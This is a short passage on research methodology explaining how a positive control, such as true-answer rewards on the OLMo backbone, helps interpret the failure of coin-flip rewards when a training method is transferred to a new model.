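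A positive control can separate some of these causes. The team trains the second backbone with a method that ought to work, using the same code, data and test. If that method also fails, the problem probably lies in the setup, the test or the backbone's starting ability. If it succeeds, the new method's failure is stronger evidence that its gains don't carry over. Shao and colleagues' true-answer rewards served as this control on OLMo, which makes the failure of coin-flip rewards on that model more convincing.
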